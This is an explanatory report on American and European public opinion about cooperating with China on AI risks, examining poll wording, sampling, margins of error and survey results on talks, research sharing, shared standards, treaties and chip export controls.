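# American and European public opinion on cooperating with China over AI risks

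## Define the agreement and learn how polls measure support for it

Cooperation with China over AI risks means arrangements between the Chinese government and Western governments meant to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A few are in place, but most are only proposed. The dangers include accidents with military systems, cyberattacks and biological weapons made easier by AI, and the loss of human control over very capable systems. Pollsters in the United States and Europe have asked the public about versions of the idea, and people on several sides of the policy argument cite the answers. A typical claim is that "the public would back an AI safety agreement with China".

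Nobody can say whether that claim is true without defining "agreement", which could mean anything from a meeting of officials to foreign inspectors in American data centres. Someone may well want the first and refuse the second. Most Americans also view China unfavourably, so the more an arrangement depends on trusting Beijing, the less safely we can infer support for it from support for a milder one.

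### Five kinds of cooperation

Talks are official or expert meetings on AI risks that commit neither side to limits. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on AI's risks and benefits (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than people, so a poll about superintelligence and a poll about this dialogue may be about different technologies. To support talks, people must accept that officials will meet with a government many of them distrust, perhaps for no result, but neither country has to give up a capability.

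An incident channel is a line for warning the other side about a serious accident or misuse. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments announced one after the same summit. In Berkowitz's account, it remained unclear what would count as an incident and what each side would have to disclose. The public would have to accept that Washington might tell Beijing about a failure in an American system and might have to act on a Chinese warning it could not check.

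In an exchange of safety research, scientists or companies would share methods for making AI safer. As a hypothetical example, an American and a Chinese laboratory might swap tests of whether a model resists being shut down. The drawback is that a competitor gains knowledge, some of which could help with more than safety, since a test that exposes a model's weaknesses also helps its developer build a better model.

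Under a shared rule, both countries promise to behave in a certain way without giving each other the means to check. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Under a rule like this, Americans give up the option of letting a machine decide and trust that China does the same. Few people want that option anyway. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly argued in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that military AI measures could help the two sides reduce accidents without unrealistic constraints on military innovation. Because Americans would give up so little under such a rule, their support for it is weak evidence that they would support a more demanding one.

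Binding limits with verification are the most demanding form of cooperation. In a binding agreement, such as a treaty, each country accepts limits on its AI development or use. Verification is how each side checks that the other complies. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI. The closest model is nuclear arms control, such as the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. An AI agreement might cap the computing power a company can use to train a model and let inspectors visit data centres. The public would have to accept slower progress or giving up some uses of AI, some foreign access to sensitive sites, and some risk that China cheats undetected.

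### Official contacts from 2024 to November 2026

US and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Biden and Xi followed with their nuclear statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made that statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, paid a state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that he and Xi discussed AI regulation there. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York that also covered AI, according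 to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi visited Washington days later, and late on 25 September the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The dialogue was to meet by November. On 17 November it was still pending, and public statements did not say who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how that would work in practice.

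These contacts produced talks, a communication channel and two shared rules. Headlines about the two governments "agreeing" on AI do not describe a binding agreement, so respondents who have seen them may have something weaker in mind when a pollster asks about an "agreement".

### Who runs the polls

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan organisation that takes no policy positions, tracks how Americans see China. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) draws on a Pew survey of 3,507 adults from late March 2026, before Trump's Beijing visit. Gallup, a commercial polling company, has tracked the same subject for decades. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign-policy think tank, polls on what the United States should do abroad. *Survey of American Public Opinion on China* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, 2026) reports the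 Council's survey with the Brookings Institution on how Washington should engage Beijing. Interviews ran from 25 September to 5 October 2026, starting on the day of the White House announcement, while the summit was still in the news.

YouGov is a commercial firm that polls online for itself and for clients. Fieldwork for its *How Americans view US-China relations* (2026) began on 18 May, three days after Trump's visit to Beijing ended. News organisations also commission polls, often with partners. For example, *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026) describes a joint survey by the broadcaster NPR, the Chicago Council and the polling company Ipsos. Such a survey can appear as an NPR poll in one article and an Ipsos poll in another, and an unwary reader will count it twice.

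Other polls come from groups with a policy to promote. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger oversight of AI, based *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) on a poll taken on 10–11 June 2026. American Compass (2026), a conservative group that has argued for cutting economic ties with China, surveyed 1,000 people about AI and China in May.

A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has a stake in the result, but that stake is a reason to check what the sponsor controlled, especially the wording of the questions and the alternatives offered. It is also a reason to check whether the sponsor released every answer or only the favorable ones. The AI Policy Institute wrote its own questionnaire, but it also published the full wording and the complete results, so anyone can check its summary against them. The text of its report describes one item as support for "international coordination", while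 the chart beside it labels the same item as coordinating *with allies* on standards. A reader who saw only the text could easily take the item as evidence about cooperating with China.

As a validation study, the institute also paid YouGov in 2023 to repeat some of its questions word for word, and the two sets of results were close. This gives limited reassurance about the institute's respondents, because YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers. It doesn't show that the questions were neutral, since any slant in the wording would be the same in both polls.

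### Who answers, and what they can choose

The organisers of a probability panel recruit survey respondents by random sampling, typically from lists of postal addresses, so that nearly every adult has a known chance of being selected. Pew's American Trends Panel and Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, which the Chicago Council uses, are both probability panels. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up themselves, often for small rewards. YouGov runs its own opt-in panel, and the AI Policy Institute obtained its respondents from opt-in panels through a supplier, Cint.

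With either kind, the pollster then weights the sample, counting some people's answers more heavily so that the total resembles the population. The AI Policy Institute weighted by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Weighting corrects only for the characteristics the pollster includes. If people who enjoy answering online surveys are also more at ease with AI than others of the same age, education and vote, these weights would not remove the error. That seems a fair worry for a question about technology. Probability panels also miss people, because many decline to join. In the Chicago Council–Brookings survey, 1,022 of 1,536 panel members finished the questionnaire, a completion rate of 66.5%, but that figure leaves out everyone who had declined to join the panel.

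Polls also differ in whom they aim to represent. Kafura and colleagues surveyed adults in all fifty states and the District of Columbia, in English and Spanish. YouGov's May poll covered adult citizens. The AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters, the people a pollster expects to vote, who tend to be older and better educated than adults as a whole. Concern about AI rose steeply with age in the institute's sample, so a poll of likely voters will probably show somewhat more concern than a poll of all adults. A claim about "the public" needs a poll of adults, but a senator wondering whether a treaty vote would be risky has good reason to care more about voters.

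The form of the question also matters. A forced choice asks respondents to pick between two stated positions, while an agree-or-disagree question gives them one statement to accept or reject. The forced choice shows respondents an alternative, although the pollster still decides how attractive to make it. Some polls offer "not sure", which between 13% and 21% of respondents chose in the AI Policy Institute's six main forced-choice questions.

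Leaving those people out can turn a plurality into a majority. In one of the six, on local data centres, 47% chose to allow them with AI safety rules, 38% chose to ban them and 15% were not sure. Without the unsure, the same answers split 55% to 45%. A poll that doesn't offer "not sure" has a similar effect, since people without an opinion have to pick a side or skip the question.

### The margin of error

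The margin of error is the range within which random sampling alone is likely to move a result, usually at 95% confidence. The formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n) × √(design effect)

Here *p* is the fraction of respondents who give a particular answer, and *n* is the number of respondents. The figure 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. Pollsters normally report the margin for *p* = 0.5, where it is widest. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sampling methods increase the variance of a result. It equals 1 in a simple random sample where every answer counts equally, and it grows as the weights become more unequal.

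The Chicago Council–Brookings survey has an *n* of 1,022 and a design effect of 1.033. The square root of 0.25/1,022 is 0.01564, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 3.07 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.016, the square root of the design effect, gives 3.1 points, the margin that Kafura and colleagues report.

The AI Policy Institute's poll had almost as many respondents, 1,007, yet the institute reports a margin of ±4.2 points. Without any design effect, the margin would be ±3.09 points. The reported margin is about 1.36 times as large, and squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 1.85. The institute does not state the design effect in its report, and because 4.2 is rounded, anything from about 1.8 to 1.9 would fit. Dividing each sample size by its design effect shows that the Chicago Council–Brookings survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 990 people, and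 the institute's poll is about as precise as one of 545.

Even that comparison makes the opt-in poll look more reliable than it is. The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, but the opt-in respondents volunteered, so their ±4.2 holds only if weighting has removed the ways they differ from everyone else. Neither survey's margin includes error caused by question wording.

The published margin of error also applies only to a single percentage from the whole sample, while many claims rest on leads or subgroups. A lead is less certain than either of the shares behind it. For two answers to the same question, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the term under the first square root becomes (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)/*n*. The nine-point lead in the data-centre question then has a margin of about ±7.7 points, so it is probably real but could be very small. Subgroups have wider margins because they contain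 fewer people. The institute's poll included about 339 Republicans, which gives a margin of ±7.2 points if the same design effect applies to them. With a similar number of Democrats, a gap between the parties would have to exceed about ten points before sampling error became an unlikely explanation. A gap of three or four points in a poll of this size therefore cannot establish whether the parties differ.

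## Establish how Americans see China and its government

Most Americans dislike China, though not as many as in 2023. In March 2026, 27% of US adults had a favourable opinion of the country and 71% an unfavourable one, according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026). In 2023 the figures were 14% and 83%. The share who chose "very unfavorable" fell from 43% in 2024 to 29% in 2026, while the "somewhat unfavorable" share rose slightly, from 38% to 41%. Many people probably moved from strong dislike to mild dislike.

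Before 2019, opinion was much more even. In Pew Research Center's telephone surveys, 52% viewed China favourably in both 2006 and 2011, and in 2017 views were 43% favourable and 47% unfavourable. The unfavourable share then rose from 48% in 2018 to 73% in the summer of 2020. Pew switched to its online panel that year, and the phone and online results are not directly comparable. When it used both methods in the spring of 2020, 66% were unfavourable by phone and 79% online. More people gave no opinion by phone (7%, against 2% online), and some may hesitate to sound harsh to a live interviewer. Favourable views were also eight points lower online, so comparing 52% in 2011 with 27% in 2026 overstates the fall, though it was still large.

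Democrats account for most of the latest rise in favourable views of China. Silver and Clancy report that the share of Democrats and Democratic leaners with a favourable view rose from 26% to 34% in a year. Among Republicans and Republican leaners it went from 16% to 18%, which could easily be sampling error. Age matters about as much as party, with 34% of adults under 50 viewing China favourably, against 19% of those 50 and older.

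Americans can view China unfavourably without considering it an enemy. When Pew Research Center asked in January 2026 whether China was a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States, 60% said competitor, 28% enemy and 10% partner. The share who said enemy was down from 42% in 2024. This share can change quickly. It fell from 35% in January 2022 to 25% that spring, then rose to 38% a year later.

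Other pollsters offer different labels and get different results. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026), 37% call China a rival, 21% an adversary, 18% a necessary partner and 2% an ally. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May survey of 1,068 adult citizens, 33% call China unfriendly and 21% call it an enemy, so 54% see it as unfriendly or worse. But only 21% to 28% chose "enemy" or "adversary" in these three surveys, so most Americans do not call China an enemy.

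### Support for engagement since 2024

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' figures have moved the same way as Pew's. On the Council's feeling thermometer, respondents rate how warmly they feel towards a country from 0 to 100. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that China's average rose from a record low of 26 in August 2024 to 39 in July 2026, which is still on the cold side of the scale. The Council's *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) put the 2024 average at 24, so the rise may be two points larger.

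The Council also makes respondents choose whether to undertake friendly cooperation and engagement with China or work actively to limit the growth of its power. The share choosing engagement rose from 40% in 2024 to 57% in 2026. The table's first two rows come from Pew Research Center, and the other two come from the Kafura and Chicago Council on Global Affairs reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
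| Favourable opinion of China | 16% | 21% | 27% |
| Unfavourable opinion of China | 81% | 77% | 71% |
| Average thermometer rating | 26 | 35 | 39 |
| Prefer engagement to limiting China's power | 40% | 53% | 57% |

The Council's 2025 survey had 2,148 respondents and a margin of error of ±2.2 points. If the other two surveys were about as precise, sampling error is unlikely to explain a year-to-year change of more than about 3.1 points (2.2 × √2). The 13-point jump from 2024 to 2025 is far above that threshold, while the four-point rise that followed is only slightly above it.

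Most of the increase came from Democrats and independents. Between 2024 and 2025, support for engagement rose 19 points among Democrats, to 66%, and 12 points among independents, to 56%. In 2025, 33% of Republicans supported it, the widest gap between the parties since the Council first asked the question in 2006.

By July 2026 Republicans had split. Kafura reports that 63% of those who identified with Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement wanted to limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans preferred engagement. A year earlier, 51% of non-MAGA Republicans had preferred limiting China. MAGA supporters made up 61% of Republicans in the July survey, so these figures imply that about 44% of all Republicans now prefer engagement. Kafura notes that the wider shift matches the direction Trump has taken since visiting Beijing.

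However, Republicans can move between the MAGA and non-MAGA groups. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs polling from spring 2026, 70% of Republicans identified with MAGA. If people drop the label but keep their views on China, the averages in both groups can change even though nobody has changed their mind.

Some organisations emphasise what has not changed. The Reagan Institute's *Freedom & Democracy* (2026), based on the institute's own summer survey, describes Americans of both parties as seeing the threat from China "with remarkable clarity". Kafura's figures are compatible with that reading, since 41% still consider China's territorial ambitions a critical threat to the United States, down from 52% in 2022.

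The engagement question also has a weakness, because a government can pursue both policies at once, for example by negotiating over nuclear weapons while restricting chip exports. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, 60% of Americans favour cooperating with China when possible and limiting its influence when necessary. The 57% who chose engagement were therefore saying which way they lean, and many would presumably keep some limits.

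### The government, the country and the people

Most of these questions are about "China", which could mean the state, the economy or the people. An AI agreement would be with the government, which Americans view less favourably than the Chinese people. In the Chicago Council–Brookings survey of September–October 2026, respondents in both parties viewed the Chinese Communist Party and the government negatively and the Chinese people favourably, according to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026). The article gives no percentages for those answers, so the size of the gap is unclear.

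Other surveys suggest that the gap is real. In 2026, 17% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they had confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs, compared with the 27% who viewed China favourably, and 71% had little or no confidence in him. In YouGov's May survey, 57% described the Chinese government as authoritarian and 3% as democratic. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs reports that 78% think China wants the dominant role in the world. Pew's 27% figure therefore probably overstates Americans' goodwill towards the Chinese leaders who would sign an agreement and have to keep it.

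The wording can also affect how people see those of Chinese descent. *Americans favor cooperation with China, despite Washington’s tougher approach* (Collitt, Jao and Tsai, 2025) describes an experiment that the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, ran with NORC, a survey research centre at the University of Chicago. Randomly chosen groups read an invented news article about intellectual property theft that blamed either "China" or the "Chinese government". Afterwards, 28% of those who had read about the government viewed Chinese immigrants very favourably, against 14% of those who had read about "China". The experiment measured feelings about immigrants and Chinese Americans, so it doesn't show whether the same change of wording would alter support for an agreement.

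Americans dislike China's government but still think it is effective. Respondents to the Chicago Council–Brookings survey credited China's system with promoting innovation, growth and good education, EconoTimes reports. When asked what gives China its global influence, 88% named technology and innovation, 86% its economy and 84% its military. Seeing China as a capable competitor could make Americans more inclined to seek limits on AI in both countries, or more determined to stay ahead.

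The same survey asked what the United States should try to achieve. Respondents across the political spectrum rated avoiding a military conflict as very important. Most Democrats also rated cooperation on shared challenges such as arms control and climate change as very important, even though they strongly disliked the Chinese government. Republicans wanted the United States to remain the stronger power and were uncomfortable with China becoming its equal. Arms control is the closest of these goals to a binding agreement on AI, but respondents may have been thinking of nuclear warheads, so their answers don't show what they think about data centres. EconoTimes' account of the survey mentions no question about AI policy.

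### What a general question about cooperation can show

In a May 2026 YouGov survey, 35% of respondents said the United States should seek a closer relationship with China, 15% wanted a more distant one, 22% wanted no change and 29% were not sure. In the same survey, 54% called China unfriendly or an enemy.

Nearly equal shares of Democrats (34%) and Republicans (35%) said "closer." This is surprising because the Council's engagement question has produced partisan gaps of up to 33 points. Respondents may have understood "closer" in different ways. A Republican pleased with Trump's recent visit to Beijing and a Democrat annoyed by tariffs could both have chosen it while picturing different policies.

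In a June 2025 Committee of 100 survey of more than 2,000 adults, 59% favoured working more closely with China's government on "diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries". Collitt and colleagues present this as bipartisan agreement, because 65% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans were in favour. The Committee's leaders argue for engagement in the same document, so the question's exact wording is worth checking.

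The Chicago Council's 2025 survey began a month later and found very different results for some groups. Democrats answered both surveys similarly, with 66% choosing engagement in the Council's. Republican support was 63% in the Committee's survey and 33% in the Council's. Republicans are unlikely to have changed their minds that much in a month. The Council's question offered an alternative that many of them like, limiting China's power, while the Committee's question, as Collitt and colleagues report it, did not. Wording does not obviously explain the difference among independents, whose support was 39% in the Committee's survey and 56% in the Council's. The two organisations may have used different methods to classify people who lean towards a party.

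"Policies that affect both countries" could include tariffs, fentanyl, student visas and Taiwan as well as AI. The question also mentions no trade-offs, so it is closer to a question about talks than about other kinds of AI cooperation. It is fair to cite the 59% against a claim that Americans want nothing to do with the Chinese government, but it is very weak evidence of support for a binding agreement.

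There is also direct evidence that Americans' general goodwill does not extend to technology. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' 2025 survey, 58% called maintaining the US technological edge a very important goal, while 43% said the same of working with China on issues of common concern. By the spring of 2026, the Council found, 69% supported a ban on American companies selling sensitive high-tech products to China, including 61% of Democrats, the party most in favor of engagement. More than half of respondents to YouGov's May survey also opposed sharing AI research with Chinese companies.

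### Why people who dislike China might want cooperation

Fear of war is one plausible reason for this support. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey of 2025, 62% of Americans called avoiding a military conflict a very important goal, including 71% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. People who distrust a nuclear-armed government have good reason to want their own officials to keep talking to it. But this fear explains a steady level of support better than it explains the rise since 2024, because the share of Republicans who gave that answer was higher in 2024, at 66%. The wish to avoid war also has limits. When YouGov asked Americans to choose between good relations with China and a strong stand to stop it from taking Taiwan by force, 36% chose good relations, 34% chose the strong stand, and the rest were unsure.

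If fear of war is the main motive, we should expect support to carry over most easily to human control of nuclear weapons or a hotline for reporting military accidents. Fear of war would give people less reason to accept limits on commercial AI models, unless they saw the models as a military danger too.

Trade fits the timing better, because Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods sharply in 2025 and support for engagement jumped that year. *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms* (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, 2026) reports the rise alongside the finding that 76% of Americans say the China tariffs have been bad for the cost of living. Support for higher tariffs on Chinese goods fell from 55% in the autumn of 2024 to 38% in the spring of 2026. The split among Republicans also fits, since most non-MAGA Republicans think the tariffs have hurt the United States, and most now prefer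 engagement.

These polls show only correlations, so they cannot separate the effect of the tariffs from that of opposition to Trump. The tariffs came under a president whom most Democrats oppose, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs suggests that Democrats who accepted competition with China under Biden may be less comfortable with Trump's version. Either explanation makes the 57% weaker evidence about AI, because someone who chose engagement to lower prices or to disagree with Trump may have no view on AI limits.

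A third possibility is that people can dislike a government and still want to work with it on a shared problem. Democrats in the Chicago Council–Brookings survey fit this description, since they dislike Beijing but want to work with it on arms control. Of the three explanations, this one would be the most favorable to an AI agreement, but it fits Republicans much less well. In 2025, only 23% of Republicans thought it very important to work with China on issues of common concern, compared with 66% of Democrats.

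The last explanation is that nobody is combining anything, and that the people who dislike China and the people who want cooperation are simply different people. Two percentages from separate questions cannot rule this out unless they are large enough. If *a* percent give one answer and *b* percent give another, the share giving both lies between these limits:

lowest possible overlap = *a* + *b* − 100, or zero if that is negative

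highest possible overlap = the smaller of *a* and *b*

In YouGov's survey, 54% called China unfriendly or an enemy and 35% wanted a closer relationship. These total only 89%, so the share who gave both answers could be anywhere from zero to 35%. Among respondents aged 65 and over, the figures were 68% and 38%, which total 106%, so at least about 6% of them, or roughly a dozen people, must have given both answers. Some people therefore hold both views, but we can't tell from these figures how common that is.

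The probability panels suggest more strongly that roughly a quarter of Americans or more must both dislike China and prefer to engage with it. Pew Research Center found that 71% viewed China unfavourably in March 2026, and Kafura reports that 57% favoured engagement in July. These figures add up to 128%, so at least 28% of adults should hold both views. The surveys had different respondents and took place four months apart, which could shift the result by several points, but the two majorities still can't be explained only by different people holding each view. At most 57% hold both, so anywhere from about half to all of engagement supporters could dislike China.

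Only a cross-tabulation, a table that counts how many respondents gave each combination of answers to two questions, can narrow that range. YouGov could make one, since the same people answered both of its questions, but its published tables break answers down only by traits such as age, party and education. Campaigners for an AI agreement would want to see this table because supporters who already like China may accept its promises fairly readily, whereas those who think its government is hostile will probably want to know how anyone would catch it cheating.

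## Find the questions that ask about AI and China directly

Pollsters very rarely ask Americans whether the United States should cooperate with China on AI. They often ask about AI and China separately, but when they combine the two, they usually present China as a competitor. Most of the percentages quoted about "an AI agreement with China" therefore come from questions about something else, such as standards shared with unnamed countries, sales of computer chips, trade, or the importance of staying ahead.

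### The 2018 survey

Academic researchers asked about cooperation before most pollsters did. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans "how likely is it that the U.S. and China can cooperate?" on five problems of AI governance (*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 2019). Each respondent judged three of the five, chosen at random. The average estimated likelihood for each problem ranged from 40% to 48%. Respondents thought cooperation most likely on value alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values) and least likely on preventing AI-assisted surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties. The low estimate for surveillance did not surprise the researchers, since the two governments take different positions on human rights.

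The 48% is the average of people's estimates of how likely cooperation is, not the share of Americans in favour of it. Someone who wants an agreement but expects Beijing to refuse would give a low number, and someone who opposes an agreement but expects Washington to sign one would give a high number. The average also doesn't show how much people disagree. It could be near 48% if everyone thought the chances were about even, or if half the respondents were nearly certain of cooperation and the other half nearly certain it would fail.

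Zhang and Dafoe did include one statement about what the United States *should* do, in an experiment on arms-race arguments. Respondents on average weakly agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. Later polls rarely specify both China as the partner and a sacrifice by the United States. But Zhang and Dafoe's results are eight years old and predate both ChatGPT and the steep rise in unfavourable views of China between 2018 and 2020, so they are poor evidence of what Americans want now.

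### What pollsters ask instead

Recent survey questions about AI and China are mostly about which country is ahead. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to lead in AI development and whether it or China was more advanced. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans care strongly about keeping a competitive edge over China.

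Other polls suggest that this concern has limits. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the US government. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Respondents rated several goals separately, so they didn't have to choose between these two, and someone who gave competition a low rating may still not want to work with Beijing.

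American Compass (2026) asked about "winning the AI race" in its May survey with YouGov. According to its summary, 54% of Americans consider winning very or somewhat important, but the figures in its chart add up to only 50% (32% very, 18% somewhat), and its discussion of the chart also describes an even split. Another 25% chose the answer that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress. People with that view may well reject limits on AI as well as the idea of a race.

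People can also oppose a race with China without wanting an agreement with it. In 2024 TIME reported an AI Policy Institute poll in which most voters were sceptical of racing China without domestic regulation. Those voters could have wanted the US to regulate its own companies without wanting any commitment from China.

### The nearest evidence for each kind of cooperation

The table shows the closest American result for each of the five kinds of cooperation. The research figures come from YouGov, the shared-rule figures from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), and the treaty figure from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

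| Kind of cooperation | Is China the partner? | Nearest result |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Yes, but only Republicans answered | A headline that Republicans want negotiations |
| Incident channel | – | None |
| Exchange of safety research | Yes, but AI research of any kind | 10% should share, 53% should not |
| Shared rule | No, "other countries" | 55% support, 26% oppose |
| Binding limits with verification | No, a general treaty on autonomous weapons | 74% in favour |

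The result on talks comes from a survey of Republican voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals* announced it with the line "Poll Finds Republicans Want Trump to Negotiate with China on AI". A headline without a percentage is weak evidence, and a poll of Republicans can't show what the whole public thinks or whether the parties differ. Respondents may also want negotiations for different reasons, since some might hope that Trump and Xi will agree on limits and others that Trump will demand an end to Chinese copying of American models.

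Without a national figure on AI talks, people may cite results about cooperation in general. The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) reports on the Committee of 100's June 2025 survey. The support it describes was for working together on diplomacy and shared policy issues in general, though the headline could be read as covering AI.

The lack of results on an incident channel is less surprising, because the two governments announced theirs in September 2026, after most of the polls discussed here had finished.

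YouGov asked all adult citizens in its May 2026 survey whether US companies should share artificial intelligence research with Chinese companies. Ten percent said they should, 53% said they should not, and 36% were not sure.

The next question was identical except that it asked about medical research. This time 39% were in favour of sharing and 31% against, with 30% unsure. Many Americans therefore object to sharing AI in particular and would accept some scientific exchange with Chinese companies. The change is greatest among Democrats:

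| Companies should share | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 39% | 55% | 37% | 27% |
| AI research | 10% | 15% | 6% | 12% |

Democrats are 28 points more willing than Republicans to share medical research, but only three points more willing to share AI research. But 64% of Republicans oppose sharing AI research, compared with 49% of both Democrats and independents. Among adults under 30, 23% would share AI research and 34% would not, while among those 65 and over, 5% would and 66% would not.

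This is the best available evidence on public support for exchanging safety research, but it probably understates that support. "Artificial intelligence research" covers everything from chip design to weapons software, and respondents had no reason to think of tests that make a model safer. The question was also about companies giving research away, and it didn't mention what they might get in return.

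### Shared standards with "other countries"

The AI Policy Institute's question on shared standards is the one people are most likely to cite as support for an AI agreement. In its June poll, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether they supported American work with "other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI". Of these, 55% were in favour, 26% were opposed and 19% were not sure. Support was 60% among independents, 55% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans. With samples of this size, the six-point gap between the parties could easily be sampling error.

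Before answering, respondents read an argument for each side. The supporters' argument was that the risks cross borders and that "coordinating with allies" would make standards more effective. The opponents' argument was that an international agreement could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". China therefore appears in the question only as a country outside the agreement.

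For this reason, the 55% doesn't measure support for an agreement that China joins. If China accepted the same standards, the opponents could no longer say that it was developing AI without restrictions, and support might rise. But support might also fall, because most Americans distrust the Chinese government and the opponents could say that it would cheat. The poll doesn't show which effect would be larger.

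The institute also asked about seven other policies, again giving arguments on both sides. Shared standards had the lowest support of the eight and the highest opposition. By comparison, a bill requiring safety tests before release had 71% support and 13% opposition. Voters who support AI rules may be less sure about making them with foreign governments, or the argument about China may be unusually persuasive.

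Republicans were the least enthusiastic, but the AI Policy Institute's report makes this hard to notice. One chart is headed "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%", but it leaves out shared standards (49%) and government-led safety standards (61%). Both figures appear in a longer chart on the previous page. Republicans still favoured shared standards by 49% to 33%, though the margin of error on that lead is about ±13 points.

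### Treaties and slowdowns

CISSM found that 74% of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. This is the closest result to support for binding limits with verification. But a ban on one class of weapon is much narrower than a limit on AI development, and an international treaty could go ahead without China.

Other polls measure support for stopping AI development at home. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would also ban superintelligence. Mousicos' *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes a September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. In that survey, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the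 firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. These results show support for limits in the US, but they don't show whether the same voters would back an agreement with Beijing to get the same limits in China.

None of these polls includes a question about a mutual slowdown, which would have to specify that China slows down too. The closest are trade-off questions in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) and in the Politico poll that Goddard summarises in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). In those questions, the risk is that the United States slows down and loses its lead. Someone could reject such a unilateral slowdown precisely because China would carry on.

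### Technology Americans would withhold

Pollsters have much better data on what Americans would withhold from China. The table shows the share who favour each restriction. The first row comes from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, the second from American Compass, and the third from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines*. The last three come from the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), which reports a separate poll of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June.

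| Restriction | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban sales of sensitive high-tech products to China | 69% | 61% | 65% | 87% |
| Ban all sales of AI chips to China | 58% | 50% | 55% | 67% |
| Limit sharing of AI software and hardware with adversaries | 64% | 61% | 59% | 72% |
| More congressional oversight of advanced chip exports (AI OVERWATCH Act) | 66% | 63% | 61% | 72% |
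| Require allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment (MATCH Act) | 63% | 59% | 50% | 77% |
| Require exporters to add security checks and report diverted chips (Chip Security Act) | 60% | 57% | 54% | 68% |

In every row, at least half of each party is in favour, and support is highest among Republicans. Two of the sponsors, the AI Policy Institute and American Compass, have a stake in the subject, and American Compass has called for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. But the Chicago Council used a probability panel and found support at least as high, so sponsors' wording and volunteer respondents are unlikely to fully explain the majorities.

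The restrictions differ a great deal, so the claim that "Americans support chip controls" is incomplete without saying which controls. The Chip Security Act would let many sales continue with extra checks, while the American Compass option would end all sales.

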